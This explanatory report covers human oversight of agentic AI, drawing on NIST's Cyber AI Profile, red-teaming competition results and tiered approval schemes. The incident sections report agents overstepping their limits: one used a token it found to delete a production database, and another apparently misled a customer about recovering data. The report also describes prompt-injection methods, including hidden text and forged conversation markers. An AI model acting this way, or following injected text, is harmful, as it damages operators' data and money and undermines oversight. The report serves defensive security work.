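# Human oversight in securing agentic AI: what it can guarantee and what training it needs

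## What agentic AI tools are and what NIST's workshops said about human oversight

Agentic AI tools are software products in which an AI model carries out tasks by acting on other systems. They can send email, edit files, run code, change records or make payments, depending on what their owners have connected. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agentic tool that makes a mistake or is manipulated by an attacker may send an email or make a payment before anyone can intervene. Many organisations therefore have a person approve or watch what the tool does, and this is the human oversight that standards bodies discuss.

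In the United States, much of that discussion has taken place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops technical standards and guidelines. In 2025 NIST began work on the Cyber AI Profile, a guide to AI and cybersecurity. It held two workshops on the guide, and participants at both called for a "human in the loop". How far that call applies to agents depends on how agents work and which AI systems the participants had in mind.

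### How an agent carries out a task

An agent is an AI model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a similar official US definition: at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. "Super intelligence" in that title means AI. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, US agencies use the new term for the same systems, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

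In this hypothetical example, whose figures are all illustrative, a company's accounts department uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An employee types one instruction, to process the day's invoices. The scaffolding passes it to the model with a list of available tools: a mailbox reader, a purchase order search, a supplier register and a payment form.

The model can only produce text, so to open a mailbox it writes a tool call, which is one request to act through software. A tool call uses a fixed format to specify the tool and the details of the request, for example the mailbox reader and message number 17. The scaffolding runs the request against the real mailbox and adds the result, an invoice for $4,200 from a packaging supplier, to the text that the model receives next. The model then requests the matching purchase order. That order is also for $4,200, so the model looks up the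 supplier's bank details with its next call and fills in the payment form with the one after. The cycle ends when the model returns a closing message, in this case a list of the invoices paid, instead of a tool call.

The model chose each step based on the previous results rather than following a sequence written in advance. If the two amounts had differed, it might have drafted a query to the supplier or paid anyway. Choosing steps this way is useful when invoices arrive in forty different layouts, but it also allows instructions hidden in an invoice to redirect the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

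### In the loop and on the loop

The scaffolding can hold a tool call before it is executed. In a human-in-the-loop (HITL) arrangement, an action runs only if a person approves it. At the invoice company, the scaffolding would hold the call that fills in the payment form and send a reviewer in accounts an approval request showing the supplier, the amount and the bank account. If the reviewer approves, the payment runs. If the reviewer rejects it, the scaffolding returns the refusal to the model like any other tool result, and the model chooses its next step.

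In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the agent acts without waiting. A person watches, perhaps through a running log of its actions, and can stop it.

If the reviewer is away, a payment waits in a queue when a human is in the loop, but goes out when a human is on the loop. Pressing a stop button afterwards will not bring the money back unless the bank can reverse the transfer. Keeping a human in the loop is the safer default, but it takes more staff time. At 200 invoices a day and two minutes each, approval takes 400 minutes, most of one person's working day. An operator (the organisation that deploys an agent and answers for it) can combine the two, for instance by letting the agent read mail under observation and holding only payments for approval.

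NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which NIST circulated before a working session on the Profile, uses the two terms side by side without defining them. An operator that borrows the wording for its own policy should therefore write down which actions must wait for a person.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and the Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, NIST IR 8596) applies an older and broader document, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), now in version 2.0. The CSF is voluntary guidance that sets out outcomes an organisation's security programme should reach. It groups them under six functions, which divide into categories and subcategories. The Cyber AI Profile is a "community profile", which means it ranks those outcomes for a particular setting, in this case AI.

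NIST's essay sorts its proposals for agents by the same six functions. The right-hand column below applies some of those proposals to the invoice agent.

| Function | What it concerns | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policy, roles and responsibility | A rule on which payments need a person's approval |
| Identify | Knowledge of one's systems and their risks | A list of every tool within the agent's reach |
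| Protect | Safeguards | Access to the four tools only, with short-lived credentials |
| Detect | Discovery of attacks and faults | Logs of tool calls and approvals, and an alert on unusual payments |
| Respond | Action during an incident | Rapid shutdown of the agent's account |
| Recover | Return to normal work | Tests of the agent before it handles payments again |

Human oversight belongs mainly to Govern, where NIST proposes that organisations define when in-the-loop or on-the-loop review is necessary, especially for high-impact or irreversible actions. Approval also appears under Protect, as a confirmation or second check on high-risk actions, and under Detect, where the logs should include the approvals granted.

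Megas and colleagues also divide the subject into three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, such as the invoice agent, and the data and suppliers they depend on. Defend covers using AI in the organisation's cyber defence, such as a tool that sorts the security team's alerts. That tool would also fall under Secure, because it is an AI system that itself needs protection. Thwart covers resilience against attackers who use AI, such as a criminal who uses it to write convincing fake invoices.

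For human oversight, the distinction between Secure and Defend matters most, because the workshop participants were talking about using AI for security work when they discussed having a human in the loop.

### How the draft came about

NIST published a concept paper in February 2025 and held the first workshop that April. In its workshop slides, NIST (2025) summarised the comments on the concept paper, giving prominence to data and the AI supply chain. It listed "human-in-the-loop" and "agentic AI" among other issues, alongside data centres. Three online working sessions followed in August and September, one for each focus area.

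The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST held the second workshop on 14 January 2026. The workshop and the comment period brought in more than 1,400 comments. According to the essay, a significant number of them dealt with agentic AI and with zero trust, the security principle that no user, device or program should be trusted by default. NIST devoted an online working session on 5 May 2026 to these two topics.

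Formal reports on both workshops appeared in August 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026, IR 8578) covers the first, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, IR 8607) covers the second. The second report's abstract names governance, the stability of the Profile over time, attack surfaces and a consistent vocabulary among the key themes. It does not name human oversight, though the list is not presented as complete. The quotable statements about a human in the loop come from two shorter accounts that NIST posted, one after each workshop, as a preview of what it had heard.

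NIST calls the next version the initial public draft. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the preliminary draft from December 2025 is still the one to work from.

### What participants said

NIST's accounts of the two workshops are nearly identical on human oversight. In *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*, participants stressed human-in-the-loop (HITL) processes and training as a means to implement and oversee "AI systems used for cybersecurity". Nine months later, NIST reported that participants at the second workshop considered the same processes and training "critical at this time in AI adoption" for these systems. It added that "HITL remains the current standard for AI accountability".

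The sentence is limited to cybersecurity, which is easy to forget when quoting it from memory. The typical case is a security analyst who uses an AI tool that ranks alerts or suggests what to do during an attack. The analyst knows the subject and can check the suggestions with other tools. A clerk who approves an agent's payments may have neither advantage. The two situations overlap, since some security teams are trying out agents that act on their own. Even so, a statement about oversight in security work is weak support for the claim that approval will secure an agent in accounting, customer service or software development.

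The remark about accountability appears under a heading about cybersecurity, but its wording covers AI in general. It describes what organisations currently do, without claiming that the practice works. Under governance, the same account also lists open questions about how to manage accountability for the outcomes of AI in cybersecurity. The two are compatible, because organisations may rely on a person's approval to show that somebody was responsible without having settled who that is. Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster and the clerk had clicked "accept" after eight seconds. The clerk approved the payment, a manager decided that eight seconds was enough, and the company chose the agent. The participants' statement does not help to decide which of the three is accountable.

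Both accounts mention training in the same sentence as HITL, but neither describes its content or length. In the first account, which gives more of the reasoning, participants found AI behaviour difficult to understand because responses vary from one run to the next and decisions are hard to interpret. They also saw a knowledge gap between AI researchers and security professionals, and wanted education and joint work across teams to close it. These points make a plausible case for training, since approval is worth little from someone who cannot tell a normal action from an odd one. However, neither account mentions a test comparing trained and untrained reviewers.

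Participants at the first workshop discussed agents as an identity problem. They said organisations would need to manage the access of "non-human identities", meaning agents and applications that log in to systems as employees do. At the second workshop, participants said that agentic AI may need special consideration in all three focus areas and that the Profile should include more examples of it. Participants also asked NIST to avoid guidelines that are too specific, because the technology changes quickly. The requests for more examples and for less specific guidelines are in tension, and NIST had to address both in the next draft.

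These views may not be representative. The second workshop gathered input from government, industry and academia, according to the abstract of IR 8607. NIST's programme for the first workshop lists panellists from Google, Databricks, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Trend Micro, all of which sell cloud or security products. Participants chose to attend, and many have an interest in what the guide recommends. The two previews report themes but not how many participants held each view. They are a useful record of professional opinion, but they contain no measurement of whether human review stops harmful actions.

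### Opinion, draft guidance and law

The case for approving agents' actions in general comes from other sources. In March 2026, companies and organisations responded to NIST's request for information on securing AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of the responses found that several wanted oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes, so that a person approves consequential actions. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta took this position, and Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. This example is much closer to the invoice agent than anything in the workshop accounts, but the position is still the opinion of firms that sell business software. In the same summary, the most frequently recommended controls were instead least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only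 as long as it needs it), isolation of the agent from other systems, and controls on its behaviour while it runs.

NIST itself, as distinct from the participants, proposed human review for agents' high-impact, irreversible or high-risk actions in the essay of May 2026. It offered this for discussion, as one item in a list of possible additions to the Profile. NIST went a little further in August 2026, in a draft guide to using AI for reports on an organisation's progress under the Cybersecurity Framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that, under the guide, qualified staff should always review AI-generated content before an organisation bases decisions on it. This instruction is NIST's own, but it covers documents written by an AI system, not actions such as making a payment or deleting a file.

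None of this is law. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, a note for the law firm Goodwin Procter, points out that NIST is a non-regulatory agency and that the Profile is voluntary for most organisations. But she adds that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's frameworks as more secure and more responsible. A company could therefore face pressure to show a human in the loop even if no statute requires one. Its legal duties come from elsewhere, and Betancourt lists alignment with privacy, record-keeping and sector rules as a separate task.

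### Three ways to add agents to the Profile

Commenters on agentic AI asked for changes ranging from a few extra examples to a new chapter. NIST turned these requests into three options for the 5 May working session.

One option was a separate section on agent security. It would describe how agents use tools and work across several systems, and what can go wrong: hijacked goals, misuse of privileges, insecure access to tools, and the difficulty of monitoring and human oversight. NIST saw an advantage in having the Profile clearly acknowledge the growing importance of agents, but it objected that a standalone section would be hard to connect with the rest of the document and harder for organisations to apply.

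Another option was to cover agents throughout the Profile by adding considerations or examples about them to the subcategories in each focus area. NIST judged this disproportionate because the Profile is meant to be technology-neutral and also covers search engines, prediction systems and chatbots.

NIST preferred to revise only the subcategories where agents make the most difference. Its mock-up used PR.AA-01, the Protect subcategory on identities and credentials, which plainly needs separate advice for agents with their own logins. This option would keep the existing structure, which readers had received well, and let the amount of text on agents vary with its relevance. NIST proposed to decide what to include by asking whether a topic applies to most uses of agents or mainly to high-risk ones, how much emphasis it deserves, and whether it differs enough from AI in general to need separate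 treatment.

This is a reasonable response to participants who wanted more about agents and less that would soon be out of date, but it is less convenient for readers with a single agent to secure. Whoever writes the approval rule at the invoice company would have to combine the policy on human review under Govern, the second check on risky actions under Protect and the record of approvals under Detect. Megas and colleagues describe a companion project that may reduce this work. It is a series of "control overlays", which are selections from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI. The planned uses include single agents and groups of agents working together, and the overlays are meant to focus on implementation.

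## How an agent can be attacked or go wrong

Before deciding which actions need a person's approval, an operator should list what could go wrong. Security specialists call this threat modelling. The list can start with what the agent reads and remembers, which tools and credentials it holds, and what it can change. The list should cover both deliberate attacks and harmful mistakes that nobody provoked.

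### Listing the threats to a deployment

Suppose the invoice company has extended its agent. Besides paying the day's invoices, the agent can now update supplier records, including bank details, and schedule payments for later dates. It also keeps notes about each supplier from one day to the next.

| Question | At the invoice company | Possible source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent read? | Supplier emails and attachments, purchase orders, the supplier register | Anyone who can send an email to the accounts address |
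| What does it remember? | Notes on each supplier, such as the usual invoice amount | Anyone whose email led the agent to save a note |
| Which tools and credentials does it hold? | Mailbox reader, order search, supplier register and payment form, each with a login | The makers of the tools, or a login that permits more than the task needs |
| What can it change? | Supplier records, scheduled payments, its own notes | An attacker who redirects the agent, or an error by the agent |

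The entries to look for are those that connect content an outsider can write with records that could cause harm if changed. The order search is fairly harmless on its own, but the mailbox reader and the register together could let a stranger change a supplier's bank details.

NIST proposes mapping the uses that involve sensitive data or autonomous decisions, alongside the inventory of an agent's tools. The inventory should record what each credential permits, which may be more than its owner intended. It should also include credentials that nobody gave the agent but that are in files it can open.

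### Why agents are exposed

An agent's model receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of a supplier's email as one continuous text. The scaffolding can put markers around the email to label it as data, and developers train models to disregard orders that arrive in such material, but a model may still follow them. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent by sending the command and the customer's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Current language models have no equivalent safeguard. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

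The agent also acts with delegated authority. The supplier register accepts the agent's changes because the company gave it a login with permission to edit records. The register therefore accepts a change prompted by a sentence in an email just as it accepts one that an employee wanted.

Agents take many steps quickly, and a mistake in one step can carry into the next. Suppose each invoice takes four tool calls and each call is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent processes about 96% of invoices without a mistake (0.99 to the fourth power). At 200 invoices a day, it gets about eight wrong. Real errors are often not independent. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong purchase order, the payment will agree with that order, so a later check of the payment against the order will find nothing wrong.

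The risk from repeated attacks accumulates in a similar way. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, describes indirect prompt injection as easy to repeat, so even a moderate success rate becomes a substantial risk as agents act more often. It also reports that instructions buried in ordinary text are harder to notice but often have less effect on the agent.

An attack can persist in an agent's stored memory. If a malicious email leads the agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks, the note remains after someone deletes the email. The agent may act on it weeks later, when all the incoming mail is harmless. NIST lists this risk, called memory poisoning, among its questions about long-running agents, but gives no evidence of how common it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a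 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted spyware instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. After an attack, the invoice company would therefore have to search the agent's notes as well as its mailbox.

Tools and connectors, the software that links an agent to outside services, often come from other companies. The model reads each tool's description and whatever the tool returns, so an attacker can use a compromised tool to influence the model, just as they could use a malicious email. A tool may also change after the operator has approved it. NIST proposes signed components, fixed versions, and a record of who supplies each part, all of which are familiar from other software.

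### From an email to changed bank details

An indirect prompt injection against the invoice agent could go as follows.

1. An attacker sends an email that looks like a message from the packaging supplier. It contains a passage in white letters on a white background, written for an AI model. The passage presents a change of bank account as a routine step in processing the supplier's invoices, to be left out of the day's summary.
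2. An employee types the usual instruction to process the day's invoices. The scaffolding fetches the email and adds its full text, including the hidden passage, to what the model receives.
3. The model writes a tool call that replaces the supplier's bank details. The scaffolding runs the call because the agent's login allows such changes.
4. Two weeks later the real supplier sends a real invoice for $4,200, which matches its purchase order. The agent takes the account number from the register and schedules a payment to the attacker.
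5. The agent's closing message lists the invoice as scheduled for payment. The company discovers the fraud when the supplier asks for its money.

The attacker needed no password. If the company requires approval only for payments, the reviewer at step 4 sees the right supplier, the right amount and an account that matches the register. The harmful action happened at step 3, which needed no approval. Criminals already send accounts departments false notices of new bank details, and a careful clerk phones the supplier before acting on one. Here the clerk never sees a notice, because the text is invisible on the screen.

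At step 3, the agent is what computer security has long called a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The attacker cannot log in to the supplier register, but the agent can, so the attacker gets the change made by supplying text for the agent to read. Every access check passes because the checks cover only the agent's identity and permissions.

Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too, but their developers can usually find the kind of request that causes the trouble and block it. An agent may act on a request phrased in any way, in any document it reads, so its developers cannot list the dangerous requests in advance. The company could prevent the change at step 3 by removing the agent's permission to edit bank details, but removing its permission to schedule payments would defeat most of the purpose of having the agent.

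### The Gray Swan competition

A large public competition in late 2025 tested how often these attacks succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack agents through text the agents read. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest. CAISI, as the NIST centre was then called, advised on the scoring and scenarios and helped analyse the data.

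Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, finance or health care, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario had a harmless task from a user, a place for the attacker's text, and a harmful action related to the task. In one, the attacker used a fake marketing email to try to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI model judged the message.

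After the removal of duplicates, 464 participants had made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants found at least one successful attack against every one of the 13 models. The rates differed widely:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5%
- Kimi K2: 4.8%
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 1.0%
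- Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%

These five cover both ends of the range. More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between robustness and scores on a test of scientific knowledge. The developer's training method appeared to matter more.

The 0.5% rate understates the risk. Participants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and for every model the number of successes kept growing with the number of attempts. The rate also excludes attacks that worked but showed in the agent's final message. Only about 24% of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 left no sign in that message, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was about 16%. If an agent makes a harmful transfer, a message that reveals it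 helps only if somebody reads it in time to stop the transfer.

Agents with tools, such as the invoice agent, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8% compared with 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training data.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy and found that no single strategy explained the results. Average success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across strategies. The most successful strategy imitated the model's own reasoning. Others forged the markers that separate a user's message from a document, or added an invented exchange in which the user had already agreed to the action. These forgeries are possible because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with its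 own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The test conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a criminal would have to guess much of this. The organisers also had the developers' additional filters switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments. The test did not cover attacks over several exchanges, which could succeed more often.

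Some of the sponsors had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its Claude models did best. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not deliberately spare one developer's products, but sponsors could still have influenced the choice of scenarios.

The concealment requirement is the part of the design that matters most for human oversight. A person who watches an agent through its summaries would have seen nothing wrong in any attack that met that requirement. The log of tool calls would show the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, though they did not test this.

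### Newer results

Models have since become harder to hijack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for how often an attacker succeeds at indirect prompt injection on the first attempt and within 15 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
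| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

The right-hand column is more useful for the invoice company, since anyone can send its accounts department 15 emails. The choice of model makes a large difference, as a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

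The Decoder also reports that attacks through a web browser failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios. This result comes from Anthropic's report on its own model in its own software. Even if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Results also depend heavily on the test and the setting. In the competition, 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. On a different Gray Swan benchmark with stronger attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against the same model succeeded, as did 33.6% of attackers with ten attempts and 63% of those with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface,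 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them. An operator should therefore look for a test that resembles its own deployment, with the same safeguards and a realistic number of attempts.

Attackers can also use better models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), AI models wrote and revised the attacks, and more capable models generally did this better. For example, Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at rewording an injection so that the defending model did not treat it as suspicious. A low attack success rate from July 2026 may not hold against attacks written with later models.

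Gray Swan had held the competition six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the developer Reflection. The scenarios include unintended financial transactions, which are the invoice company's main worry. Gray Swan has also organised a bug bounty against agents in the scaffolding that companies use in production. Its results should be more informative about finished products than tests of models with their filters removed.

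### An error without an attacker

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. No attacker had manipulated the agent. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* within days, before he knew whether the data could be recovered.

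According to Crane, the agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 and was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. The agent then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

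In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that an agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Deletions through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours.

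The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab says narrower types were available but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the backups only appeared to be missing, that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere, and that the customer got all the data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

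Crane is the only source for the model, the nine seconds, the nature of the task, and the written rules against destructive actions that he says he had given the agent. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. This is weak confirmation, because Railway would have had a record of the request but probably not of what led to it.

Crane's most widely noticed evidence is a "confession" in which the agent, answering his question afterwards, listed the rules it had broken. A language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action, so the confession adds little to the record of tool calls. An earlier case shows the risk of relying on an agent's own statements. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze on changes, then appeared to mislead the customer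 about whether he could recover the data.

NIST's essay uses the term "goal drifting" for an agent that moves away from its assigned task, and PocketOS seems to be an example. A filter against malicious text would not have helped, because there was no malicious text. The error was so damaging because the agent could reach a powerful token and the deletion took effect immediately. Both conditions would have been just as useful to an attacker.

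Railway's documentation had disclosed that second condition. In the help forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. An operator could have found this out while listing what the agent could change.

Human approval might have prevented the deletion, but only if the approval request had made clear what would be deleted. The agent's request to Railway identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, without the word "production". A reviewer who saw only that string could easily have mistaken the volume for part of the test system, as the agent later said it had done.

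### Is an agent just software?

The PocketOS case gives considerable support to the view that an agent is just software and that existing controls are enough. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither measure depends on how AI models work. Railway's remedy was to extend the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Most of NIST's proposals for agents are also familiar security controls: least privilege, short-lived credentials, passwords kept out of files and prompts, separate test and production systems, and tamper-resistant logs.

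Many companies have long barred the person who edits suppliers' bank details from also making the payments. The invoice company gave both jobs to one system when it extended its agent. Separating them again would make the fraud described above harder, with or without AI.

Other controls transfer less well to agents. Programs commonly check incoming data for forbidden characters or commands, but a prompt injection can consist of polite, ordinary sentences. Filters that recognise known attacks help until attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for attacks that got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

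Testing also proves less about an agent than about a conventional program. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same input, so a developer can confirm that a fault is gone. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed the second time. An agent that resists an attack once in a test may therefore fail to resist it later. Further training makes attacks succeed less often but does not eliminate the vulnerability as a software patch can.

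Written instructions are another weak point. A company can hold an employee to a rule against deleting production data, but the same rule in an agent's instructions influences the model's output without blocking the tool call. Crane makes this argument and proposes putting the limits in the systems that receive the agent's requests.

Designers of those systems often assumed that a caller with valid credentials means what it asks. Abdelwahab notes that Railway built its interface for scripts and for engineers who know why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. The objection is therefore right that existing controls can limit the damage a misled or mistaken agent can do. They are much weaker against a harmful action that the agent has permission to take, such as the change of bank details, which came through a valid login and in the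 correct format. To stop that change, someone has to confirm the new account with the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the email.

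## Deciding what a person must approve and what the reviewer sees

A clerk who phones a supplier to confirm a new bank account can stop a fraud that passes every access check, but the call takes several minutes. No company can check everything an agent does that carefully. The operator therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval and show the reviewer enough information to judge them.

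The number of actions a person must review depends heavily on which ones require approval. Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,000 actions on an ordinary day. About 900 are reads and drafts, which change nothing outside the agent's own workspace. Another 80 are record changes that an employee can undo, such as marking an invoice as matched to its order. The remaining 20 are payments or changes of bank details. The company now pays each supplier once a day for all invoices due, so its 200 daily invoices lead to only 18 payments.

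A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions would need 8.3 hours, a full working day, and would never have time to phone anyone. Reviewing only the 20 payments and bank changes, at four minutes each, takes 80 minutes. That is about a sixth of the time, and each risky action gets eight times as much attention. This is safe only if the 20 actions the company selected include every one that needs review.

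### Sorting an agent's actions

The sorting takes five steps.

1. List every action the agent can take, in terms of what it changes. "Edit the supplier register" is too broad, because the same tool can correct a postcode or replace a bank account.
2. Rate the harm the action could do if it were mistaken or malicious, including anything it would make possible later.
3. Rate how easily someone could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice in time to do so.
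4. Rate its exposure to untrusted input, meaning whether an outsider's text could have reached the model before it chose the action.
5. Assign the action to one of five rules: act freely, act and notify, wait for approval, wait for two approvals, or never act.

For the invoice agent, the result could look like this.

| Action | Per day | Harm | Reversible? | Exposed to outsiders' text? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
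| Read emails, orders and records; write drafts | 900 | Low | Nothing to reverse | Yes | Act freely |
| Update invoice status or the agent's notes on suppliers | 80 | Low to medium | Yes, from saved versions | Yes | Act and notify |
| Pay a supplier up to $100,000 | 17 | Medium | Only if the bank can recall the money | Yes | Wait for approval |
| Pay a supplier more than $100,000 | 1 | High | Only if the bank can recall the money | Yes | Wait for two approvals |
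| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | High, because later payments follow | The record yes, the money perhaps not | Yes | Wait for two approvals |
| Change its own permissions, delete logs, or edit suppliers' phone numbers | 0 | High | Often not | Yes | Never act |

Three of the day's actions need a second person, so the total review time rises from 80 minutes to 92.

Official guidance uses similar criteria. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The procedure above replaces likelihood with exposure to untrusted input, because a company can work out exposure from the design of its system but has no error rate for an agent it has just installed. Singapore's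 Infocomm Media Development Authority counts such exposure among the factors that raise the likelihood of harm, along with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends "taint tracing", which means mapping every path that untrusted data can take through the system.

The exposure column in the table is "yes" in every row because the agent starts every task by opening email. The column would matter more for an agent that paid fixed monthly rents from an internal schedule. The company might let that agent pay without approval and send a notice. But low exposure alone should not exempt an irreversible action from approval, since the agent that deleted the PocketOS database had read no malicious text.

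Phone numbers are in the bottom row because a clerk may confirm a new bank account by calling the number in the register. An attacker who had changed that number first would answer the call. A rating based only on direct effects would group phone numbers with the harmless record changes. The Five Eyes agencies warn more generally that agents may chain actions in unforeseen sequences and turn minor errors into major problems.

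Reading also becomes riskier if the agent can send information out of the company. If the company later lets the agent email suppliers, an injected instruction could make it read one supplier's prices and send them to another. The company therefore has to repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool. The agencies describe an invented procurement agent whose owner checked its permissions only at the start. An attacker who took over a minor tool in the agent's workflow could modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

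Acting with notice works only if somebody reads the notice while the change is still easy to undo. At the invoice company, the register could produce a daily list of the 80 changes, so the list does not depend on the agent's account. The agent's notes need the closest review because they are at risk of memory poisoning.

Dayos, a Singapore company that builds automation software, sorts the work of its own IT support agent in much the same way, according to an IMDA case study. It scores each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through once the user confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything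 is done. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and permissions.

IMDA gives no error rates for this arrangement. The arrangement may also have a gap, because the user who confirms a password reset is the person who requested it. The confirmation shows that the agent understood the request, but not that the request came from the right person. An operator should therefore check whether the person who confirms an action is independent of the person who requested it.

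Some organisations classify whole agents instead. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets before deployment. This helps a large company manage many agents, but a single grade for the invoice agent would not show which of its actions should wait for a person's approval.

### When official guidance calls for a person

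NIST, the Five Eyes agencies and IMDA all recommend human review for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes more than 80 responses to NIST's request for information and lists risk-tiered human oversight among the most common concrete requests.

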